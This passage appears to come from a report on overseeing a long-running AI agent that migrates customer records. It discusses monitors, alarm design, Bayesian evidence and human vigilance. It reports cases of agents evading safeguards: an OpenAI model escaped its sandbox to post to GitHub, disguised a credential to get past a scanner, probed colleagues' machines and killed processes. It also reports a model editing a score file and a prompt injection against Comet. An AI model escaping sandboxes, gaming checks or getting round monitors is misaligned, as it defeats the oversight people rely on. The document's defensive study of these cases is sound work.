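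The company moving its customer records can measure many results directly. It can count the rows in each database and compare checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a record's contents that almost certainly differ if the contents differ by even one character. Its hosting provider's billing records, which the agent can't edit, show how much data left the server. The five vital signs below use measurements of this kind, and each has a first response that supervisors can carry out before they know the cause.

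| Vital sign | Measurement | Source outside the agent | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records intact | Customer records that the agent's account has changed or deleted | Audit log of the old database | At the first one, remove the account's write access |
| Copy complete | Missing records, and the delay before customers' changes reach the new database | Counts through a separate read-only account | If the gap keeps growing, call an engineer |
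| Copy accurate | Fields that differ in a random sample of records | Comparison program by an engineer outside the project | If errors exceed a set rate, stop loading |
| Data kept inside | Destinations contacted and volume sent | Provider's network and billing records | At an unapproved destination, cut internet access |
| Room to work | Free disk space on both databases | Provider's monitoring | Below a set level, pause copying and add storage |

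The first and fourth signs cover the two prohibitions in the agent's instructions. The fifth can give a warning before any harm occurs, as in the second-night scenario, which begins with a shortage of disk space.

A row count measures how many records exist, but says nothing about their contents. If supervisors use it to judge the whole copy, they repeat the mistake with the pressurizer level. In the hour-6 scenario, the counts match throughout, but a random sample would probably expose the swapped days and months long before hour 40. If 1% of records are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

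1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Checksums can cover every record, but the two databases may store dates differently, so a program has to convert both to a common format first. If the company reuses the agent's conversion program for this, the day and month will be swapped on both sides and the checksums will still match. The engineer who writes the comparison must therefore work from the old database's documentation, not the agent's code.

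Billing records have different weaknesses. They may arrive hours late, and a file of a few hundred customers is too small to noticeably change the total. The fourth sign therefore also uses the list of destinations, which would include an outside file-checking service even if the agent sent it only one batch.

Supervisors also need to deal with signs that are always slightly abnormal. If the copying delay exceeds its limit every evening because the website is busy, people will start to ignore it, as Zewe ignored the hot pipe. The company should either fix the delay or set a limit that allows for the busy hours. It also needs a rule for missing readings. For instance, if the audit log stops arriving, the agent could lose write access until the log returns.

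### How far one check should change a supervisor's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 2% of runs like this one drift, meaning that the agent departs from its instructions in a way that matters. The agent reports that it is "on plan" in 90% of drifted runs and 98% of sound ones. These figures are illustrative. After such a report, the chance of drift is

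(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 1.8%

The agent's reassuring report barely changes the estimated chance of drift, because a drifted agent would probably have written it too. An admission of trouble is more informative. It appears in 10% of drifted runs and 2% of sound ones, so it raises the chance of drift from 2% to about 9%.

Now suppose that an outside check, such as the sample comparison, fails in 70% of drifted runs and 5% of sound ones. After one failure, the chance of drift is

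(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 22%

The agent has still probably not drifted, because sound runs are so much more common that they produce most of the failed checks, even though only 5% of them fail. But the failure raises the chance of drift from 2% to about 22%, which justifies a closer look. If the supervisor asks the agent about the failure and it replies that everything is on plan, the chance falls only to about 21%, assuming its reports are as reliable after a failed check as before. A pass on the original check would have lowered the chance from 2% to about 0.6%, which is proportionally a much larger change than the agent's report produces.

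The calculation is simpler with odds. Before any evidence, the odds of drift are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The failed check is 14 times as likely in a drifted run as in a sound one (0.70 / 0.05), which makes the odds 14 to 49, or 2 to 7. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also fails, the odds multiply by 14 again and become 4 to 1, an 80% chance of drift.

Here, two checks are independent if, among sound runs, a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely, and the same is true among drifted runs. Two programs that calculate their results from the same log don't meet this condition, because if the log has lost an hour of entries, both will fail however well the agent has behaved. In the extreme case, the second program fails every time the first one does, in sound and drifted runs alike, so its failure adds no evidence and the chance of drift stays at 22%.

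Many real pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose that, once the first check has failed, the second also fails in 90% of drifted runs and 50% of sound ones. The second failure multiplies the odds of drift by only 1.8, which raises the probability from 22% to about 34%. A supervisor who treated the two checks as independent would put it at 80%. So before adding another indicator, the company should ask which logs, accounts and programs it shares with the existing ones. For example, the sample comparison shares almost none of these with the provider's network records, but two row counts taken from the same overnight copy of the database share nearly all of them.

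The pipe temperature, the water in the sump and the shaking pumps gave the operators at Three Mile Island three fairly independent signs of a leak. A crew can find a harmless explanation for any one of these, but three separate harmless causes are much less likely to coincide in one morning. The operators never put the readings together. Grouping the key readings on one screen would make it easier for a supervisor at night to compare them.

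### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

Reactor operators can use pressure and temperature together to tell whether water is close to boiling, because the same physical law holds in every reactor. No such law connects disk space or row counts with an agent's goals. The vital signs measure the effects of its actions. If the agent decides in hour 30 that certain tables are disposable and deletes them in hour 31, all five signs can look normal until the deletion. Only the reasoning trace might give a warning before then, and it is unreliable.

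Unlike a reactor, an agent can also adapt to being measured. It can read the files and error messages on its server and may discover how a check works. If it learns that the two row counts must match, it could add blank records until they do. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it could mistake matching counts for the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 took a similar shortcut in its safety audit when it edited the score file.

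This kind of adaptation also changes the Bayes calculation. If drifted agents learn to pass the sample comparison, and it fails in only 10% of drifted runs instead of 70%, a failure raises the chance of drift from 2% to just 4%. The display would look the same, so a supervisor who relied on the old figures would be overconfident. The company can reduce this risk by running its comparison program on a machine the agent can't reach and by choosing the sample only after the records have loaded. It should also occasionally plant known errors in test runs, much as nuclear plants compare a valve with its indicator.

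The company has an easier job than a nuclear plant in one respect, because it can count the rows in a database exactly and easily, while the nuclear industry spent years arguing about a gauge for the water in a reactor vessel. But this advantage depends on the task. The company can compare a copied customer database with the original, but it has nothing similar to compare a market forecast or a legal strategy with. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a coding agent with a narrow job, a set of tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that operates an account through the screen.

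## Programs that review the whole trajectory

Most of the five vital signs change only after the agent has acted. A monitor can sometimes warn the supervisor earlier, because it reads the steps that lead up to an action. How early depends on how many of those steps it considers together.

### Why checking single actions fails

Many safety controls examine each action separately, as the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code does. They block forbidden actions, refer sensitive ones to a person and allow the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI described how this approach failed with an internal model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying and looked for a way around it.

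In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked its outside access, then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

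In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning trace and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone who read the blocked attempt and the next few steps together would have understood what was happening, but the scanner only looked for credentials.

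The agent moving the customer database could break a rule in the same piecemeal way without any such intent. It reads 200 customer records to study their format, which it is allowed to do. It saves them in a file called "sample", which is also harmless. An hour later, it uploads "sample" to an outside service that checks file formats. A control that examines only the upload cannot detect that the file contains customer data.

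*TRACE* (2026) names three patterns of evidence in a long trajectory: compositional, delayed and sparse. The evidence from the upload is compositional, because the upload looks harmful only in combination with the earlier steps. The evidence from the conversion rule that swaps day and month in hour 6 is delayed, because the rule's effects appear much later. Evidence is sparse when it consists of a single deletion among thousands of routine queries.

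### OpenAI's pause and its new safeguards

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions on long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

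To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, after some file searches stalled, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to end on that machine. The command did no harm because it timed out. The same command on the server used for the database move could have stopped the copying software halfway through a batch.

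OpenAI doesn't report what share of bad actions the monitor would stop or how often it raises false alarms, though it says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replay is also limited because the model doesn't always repeat the same action on a second run. OpenAI already knew how the model had misbehaved on these tasks, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed, but it could report only what it detected.

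### From the record to a decision

A trajectory monitor reads the harness's record of the run, which the company should keep where the agent can't edit it. Because a complete record is expensive to keep and process, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more detail where the risk is higher. They point to network security, where companies may log only one in 1,000 data packets. Sampling at that rate would almost certainly miss a single deletion. For the database move, the company could keep every write, deletion and outgoing connection, and sample only the routine reads.

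The next step is to group related entries, such as everything the agent did to the address table, even if spread over two days. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules, so a person can trace every group back to the original entries. *TRACE* instead trains a model to compress the relevant evidence into a compact numerical form, which a second model uses alongside the raw record. The trained model may pick up patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, but a supervisor can't read the compressed evidence.

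The monitor then judges the groups against the original instructions from the start of the run, which it needs because compaction may have removed a prohibition from the agent's context. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for tracking whether the agent is still acting in its assigned role, pursuing the authorised goal and relying on evidence that it actually has. Language models turn the task and each step into structured descriptions, and fixed rules then update the level of trust and determine whether to intervene. A reviewer can replay the calculation afterwards and find the step at which trust fell, although the descriptions may be wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses the related task of predicting during a run whether a web agent will fail, using only the visible trajectory.

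If the judgment crosses a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A useful alarm identifies the rule that may have been broken and links to the relevant steps, so the supervisor doesn't have to search through the log. The alarm also needs to be fast. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

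Finally, the supervisor reads the linked steps and decides whether the agent should continue, change course or stop. If they write down why, the company can later work out which alarms were useful.

### How well models do as monitors

Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench in October 2026 to test whether language models can find the decisions in an agent's work that a person should check. It has three tests of 100 cases each, all from software engineering.

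In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several rules from a project's task document, and the monitor must find behaviour in the code that the shortened document doesn't cover. In SilentSwap, they make five changes that alter what a program does while all its existing tests still pass, and the monitor must find them. Swapping day and month in a conversion rule could be one such change. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done, for example deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor receives the record up to the objection and must identify the decision the user objected to.

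The researchers tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6, two DeepSeek models, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each model worked once from the raw material and once from an "evidence-grounded behavior graph". To build the graph for a session, an ordinary program cuts the record into pieces and notes where each came from. It combines the user's requests with the agent's actions and reports, groups these by task, and links tasks that refer to one another. For code, it similarly groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call each other or share data.

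All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range across the eight models.

| Test | What the score measures | Raw material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing rules without inventing others | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Identifying the code responsible for each change | 0.17–0.51 | 0.23–0.61 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

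The graph helped in most comparisons, but it helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. In FeedbackTrace, all eight models cited a correct piece of evidence more often with the graph, and the best result rose from 55 to 61 sessions out of 100. The best score for identifying the decision itself barely changed.

An audit of three of the models helps to explain this. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the model had already received the relevant events. The same was true of roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the other two tests. A better search tool would not have prevented these failures, because the models had the evidence and misjudged it.

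Monitors also did worse on longer records. With the raw record, the same three models cited correct evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third of FeedbackTrace and 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third to 53%. Long sessions may be harder for other reasons as well, but the trend is worrying for a 60-hour run, because days of database work could produce many times the roughly 86,000 tokens in the median session of the longest third.

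These tests were easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the models knew that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising and that every SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes. Sun and colleagues ran a separate trial in which half of the 100 cases for each test needed no warning. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a warning and 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If we multiply the true positive and true negative rates, as OpenAI does to score monitorability, Luna scores 0.94 × 0.16 = 0.15, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from flipping a coin, and GLM-5.3 scores 0.45.

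Two language models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, graded the answers that required interpretation. They agreed in 40 of 48 comparisons on whether the graph had helped, but Qwen gave noticeably lower marks for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace.

The researchers also built the graph into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran it on five research tasks, once with the review tools and once without. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a connection to an outside service worked. It reported success without the tools, but with them it found that the test had reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. A monitor for the database move would need to catch the same error if the agent treated "request accepted" as proof that records had arrived. Because there was only one run per condition, the results can illustrate how the tools work but can't measure how often they help.

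### How many alarms are real

A monitor that checks every step can have a very low error rate and still interrupt often. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and that these errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce this chance to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000.

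If the database move takes 20,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% produces 20 false alarms on average, or two to three per eight-hour shift. But the errors will probably cluster. For example, a monitor that misclassifies the agent's progress markers as changes to customer records may raise an alarm every time the agent writes one. The supervisor would then have several quiet hours followed by dozens of identical alarms.

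Judging each session as a whole avoids the build-up of errors across steps, but most alarms can still be false if misconduct is rare. Suppose that 10 sessions in 10,000 are bad, and that the monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

Perfect detection would raise this share only to about 9%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

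A second, more careful check on the flagged sessions can have a similar effect. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, about 45% of the remaining alarms are real. The company then finds about eight of the 10 bad sessions instead of nine. This calculation also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently.

The AgentMonBench results look worse when put through the same calculation. Suppose one session in ten contains a decision the user should check. An alarm from GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph would raise the probability that a session contains such a decision from 10% to only 11%, because the model flags nearly everything. An alarm from GLM-5.3 would raise it to 27%, but that model would miss almost half of the sessions that contain one.

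### What refineries and hospitals learned about alarms

In July 1994, lightning struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disrupted production. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, operators then received more than one alarm every two to three seconds for several hours, and several of them failed to notice that liquid was building up in a vessel. The vessel overflowed, and the release caused an explosion about five hours after the lightning strike. The official report, which Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. At times that morning, operators did nothing but acknowledge alarms.

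EEMUA 191, an industry guideline first published in 1999, and ISA 18.2, a standard published in 2009, have since shaped how plants manage alarms. According to ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Guidance from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood". The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

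Plants also restrict what counts as an alarm. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that requires no action from the operator belongs in a log. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, advises plants to set alarm levels so that operators can complete the defined response before the situation gets worse.

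Hospitals have had similar trouble with bedside monitors, which raise alarms for abnormal heart rhythm, breathing or blood pressure. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, with 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found 88.8% were false. Staff who hear so many alarms stop responding to them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. In 2010, a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit could recall hearing.

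Even a correct alarm can be useless. Drew and colleagues found 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, but 93% of the episodes were too short to need treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require any intervention. An agent monitor that reports every failed command will have the same problem, because agents routinely correct failed commands and continue.

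Adjusting the settings may not be enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a pilot project in one intensive care unit, found that new default settings and standard staff training did not solve the problem. Drew and colleagues recommend tailoring the settings to each patient, adding a short delay to some alarms, and using all the available heart signals instead of a few. A delay would suit an alarm about mismatched row counts, which often correct themselves as copying catches up, but it would be dangerous for an alarm about a deletion.

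### Alarm rules for the database move

The company can adopt the plants' main rule, which is that each alarm needs a defined response. If nobody can write down a response to an event, the monitor should log it without raising an alarm. The company also needs to prioritize its alarms. EEMUA 191 suggests that about 5% should be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, so that high-priority alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

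| Alarm | Priority | Defined response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to get around a refused command | High | Pause the agent and read every step since the refusal | At once |
| Agent prepares to delete a table in the old database | High | Block the command until an engineer confirms what the table holds | Before it runs |
| Agent skips or rewrites a failing test | Medium | Ask an engineer whether the test still matters | One hour |
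| Agent's report contradicts the log | Medium | Correct the report and check the vital signs | One hour |
| Agent repeats a failing command | Low | Check whether the work is still advancing | End of shift |

The plants' limit of one alarm every ten minutes, or 48 per eight-hour shift, needs adjusting for agents. A refinery operator may be able to deal with an alarm in a minute or two by checking a gauge and opening a valve. If an agent's supervisor needs 15 minutes to read and understand the steps behind each alarm, 48 alarms would take 12 hours, and a supervisor who can spare two hours per shift could handle only eight. The company should therefore set the monitor's thresholds according to how much time its supervisors have.

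Srikumar and Nguyen add that the reviewer needs to know the subject, because triage skills alone aren't enough to judge whether an agent's decision was defensible. They cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

Periodic review keeps the alarm system usable as the work changes. Emerson, another supplier of control systems, gives plants example targets. The ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5% of all alarms, and the plant should act if they exceed 20%. It should also act if the system spends more than 5% of its time in flood, or if more than five alarms stay active for over 24 hours. With only a few alarms per shift, the company can't use these percentages for a single run, but it can review every alarm at the end of each day, fix the causes of repeated ones, and compare results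 across several runs.

Silencing a frequent alarm is riskier with an agent than with a refinery. OpenAI warns that a model on a long task can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around the system, and a muted alarm creates a new blind spot. A company that mutes an alarm should still log the events and have someone check a random sample.

### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A monitor that uses the same language model as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake of reading every date as day-first, and so miss the error in the conversion program. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its conversion rules wrong and the monitor misjudges 10% of the rules it reviews. If their errors are independent, 1% of the rules will be faulty and get past the monitor. If they make errors on the same rules, the monitor will catch none of the faulty ones.

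*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. It finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The study used models available in early 2025, so the overlap among current models may differ. If the trend has continued, choosing a monitor from another developer offers less protection than it appears to.

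A monitor that resembles the agent can also help. In the Codex trial, the agent found problems it otherwise left unreported when it reviewed its own work with a checklist and the original evidence. Self-review probably works better for oversights than for false beliefs, because a second reading may reveal a skipped check but is less likely to correct a wrong assumption about date formats.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) presents a stronger case for similarity. The researchers gave an observer access to a model's internal activity and trained it to answer questions about that model, rewarding answers that matched the model's behaviour. Outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse. A company that rents its agent's model cannot access this internal activity and must rely on monitors that read the visible record.

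A monitor from a different developer is a sensible choice for such a company only if it also monitors well. With the evidence graph, Kimi K3 scored 0.56 on SpecGAP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.22, a gap large enough to outweigh a modest difference in blind spots. Even two very different models can both fail if they read the same misleading text. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a web page with hidden instructions that directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. A monitor that reads the agent's trajectory may read such instructions too.

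*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends several layers of monitoring that ideally fail for different reasons. The sample comparison and the provider's network records are useful here because neither depends on a language model's judgment. To choose the language-model layer, the company could give the agent and each candidate monitor the same 200 conversion rules, 40 of which contain known errors, and count how many of those errors both the agent and that candidate accept.

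## How well people watch and approve

In the database move, a supervisor responds to every alarm by reading some steps and making a decision. The supervisor must also notice what the monitor missed, and may have to approve certain commands before they run. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War and have found that training and motivation don't prevent people from missing things. Research on approving an agent's commands is far newer, and much of the large-scale data comes from one company, Anthropic.

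### Watching for rare signals

British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the small blips on their radar screens the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why.

Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second, and the volunteer had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some volunteers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

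*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that people's detection of rare signals fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour experiment, then more slowly for the rest of it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Volunteers who took a half-hour break recovered fully. Warning volunteers to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference. A phone call halfway through, encouraging them to try harder, sharply improved detection, but waiting for the call made their detection worse overall. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, treats the call as a useful interruption and reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

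Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. A watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, or may grow more cautious, demanding stronger evidence before reporting one. Greater caution reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers grew more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while. A company could ask a cautious supervisor to report weaker suspicions, but this would do little to help one whose attention has wandered.

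Following an agent's log differs from the clock test in several ways. If the database move takes 20,000 steps, five to six steps appear per minute on average, which is close to the slower rates in vigilance experiments. But the steps arrive in irregular bursts, and irregular timing makes detection worse. The whole run may contain one harmful deletion, rather than one signal in every 100 events. Recognising a harmful command also takes more thought than recognising a skipped step on the clock.

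Experiments with more complex displays gave conflicting results. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal onwards. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. These results give good reason to expect that an agent's supervisor will miss events even early in a shift, but they don't show how quickly the supervisor will tire.

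### Complacency and loss of situation awareness

People also watch less closely when a machine has been reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers operated a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

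When the volunteers had only the engine to watch, they detected failures very well under both conditions, so boredom can't fully explain the result. People with several tasks shifted attention away from the one that seemed not to need it. A night supervisor who also answers email or watches other agents is in a similar position once the monitor has worked steadily all evening.

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to understand it. This takes situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means for the goal and what is likely to happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices, and had different amounts of control over the result. When the system failed, people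 with low situation awareness took longer to decide without it, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

In the database move, a supervisor might clear every alarm for six hours without learning how the agent decides which tables are abandoned. If the agent then proposes to delete 12 tables, the supervisor must first find out what they are while the disk continues to fill.

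### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such problems are hard to prevent through design. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they can't automate all of it, so they leave the operator to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't. Checking means watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Taking over requires practice and up-to-date knowledge of the process, and the operator gets little of either while the automation does the work. As the automation improves, the operator practises less, and the failures that remain are those the designers did not foresee.

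Bainbridge also pointed out that if designers chose a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If designers add an alarm, someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write down readings doesn't guarantee their attention, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

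The argument is weaker where checking is easier than doing the work. For example, a supervisor can compare the number of records in two databases without knowing how to write the copying program. The argument is stronger when the agent decides that a table can be deleted, because the supervisor may have to repeat much of the agent's investigation to check that decision.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to the training of AI agents. Tired supervisors approve proposals that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as evidence of good work, training could produce more such proposals, which would further weaken supervision. They present this as a risk and don't demonstrate that it has happened.

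### How often people catch a dangerous command

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many permission requests that they stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't show how carefully people read the requests, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

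Anthropic tested whether people would approve commands it knew to be dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action can go ahead.

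Each of the 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to work out the full set of results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

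Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the classifier had made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The exact gap is uncertain with so few cases, but asking people to approve everything the classifier allowed would clearly have added little protection in this test.

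The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who handled many requests may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster, so repetition may not explain the whole decline.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this study, which matters because a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

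Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its earlier tests, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. If a supervisor typed "free up some disk space" during the database move, a classifier might classify this as permission to delete tables.

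When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. A person who has had little to do for hours then has to judge the actions that the automation couldn't settle, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with its study if reviewers examine a few changes carefully, which they would not do when answering a stream of ordinary permission requests.

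### What experienced users do

In a February 2026 study of real Claude Code use, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic bases its view that experienced users move from approving to watching on these figures, and its August data give that view some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to pay attention when a decision affects the direction of the work.

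The same figures could also describe people who check less. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with preventing harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, took a more sceptical view of the study, writing in a headline that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

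Data from outside Anthropic also show that users often object. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when they relied on the agent to write all the code, a practice called vibe coding. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Users can therefore object often and still miss many faults. The ratio doesn't measure the effect of inattention, though, because the projects may have differed in other ways.

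These findings suggest that experienced users pay attention to whether the agent is producing what they want. There is much less evidence that they notice rare, harmful actions whose effects aren't immediately visible. Researchers could test this by giving new and experienced users the same planted harmful commands, including some that run automatically unless the user interrupts, and comparing how many each group stops.

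### Shorter watches and rotation

Mackworth's results suggest dividing continuous watching into half-hour periods. If two people took turns throughout the database move, the company would have to pay for 120 hours of supervision instead of 60. The two would also have to brief each other every time they switched.

Shorter breaks may bring much of the same benefit. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched for signals on a clock-like device while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. A supervisor could take such breaks without handing over responsibility, though the monitor would still need a way to call them back for an urgent alarm.

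Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but they don't test either with people supervising agents. Anthropic's study suggests that people would still let most dangerous commands through even if they stayed fresh, because testers blocked only about 17% of them early in a session.

The company could also replace much of the watching with scheduled work. For example, every half-hour the supervisor could check the five vital signs, compare the copying's progress with the last prediction, and predict how far it should get in the next half-hour. This would keep the supervisor working out what is happening, which Endsley and Kiris found people tend to do less under automation.

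### Fewer and larger decisions

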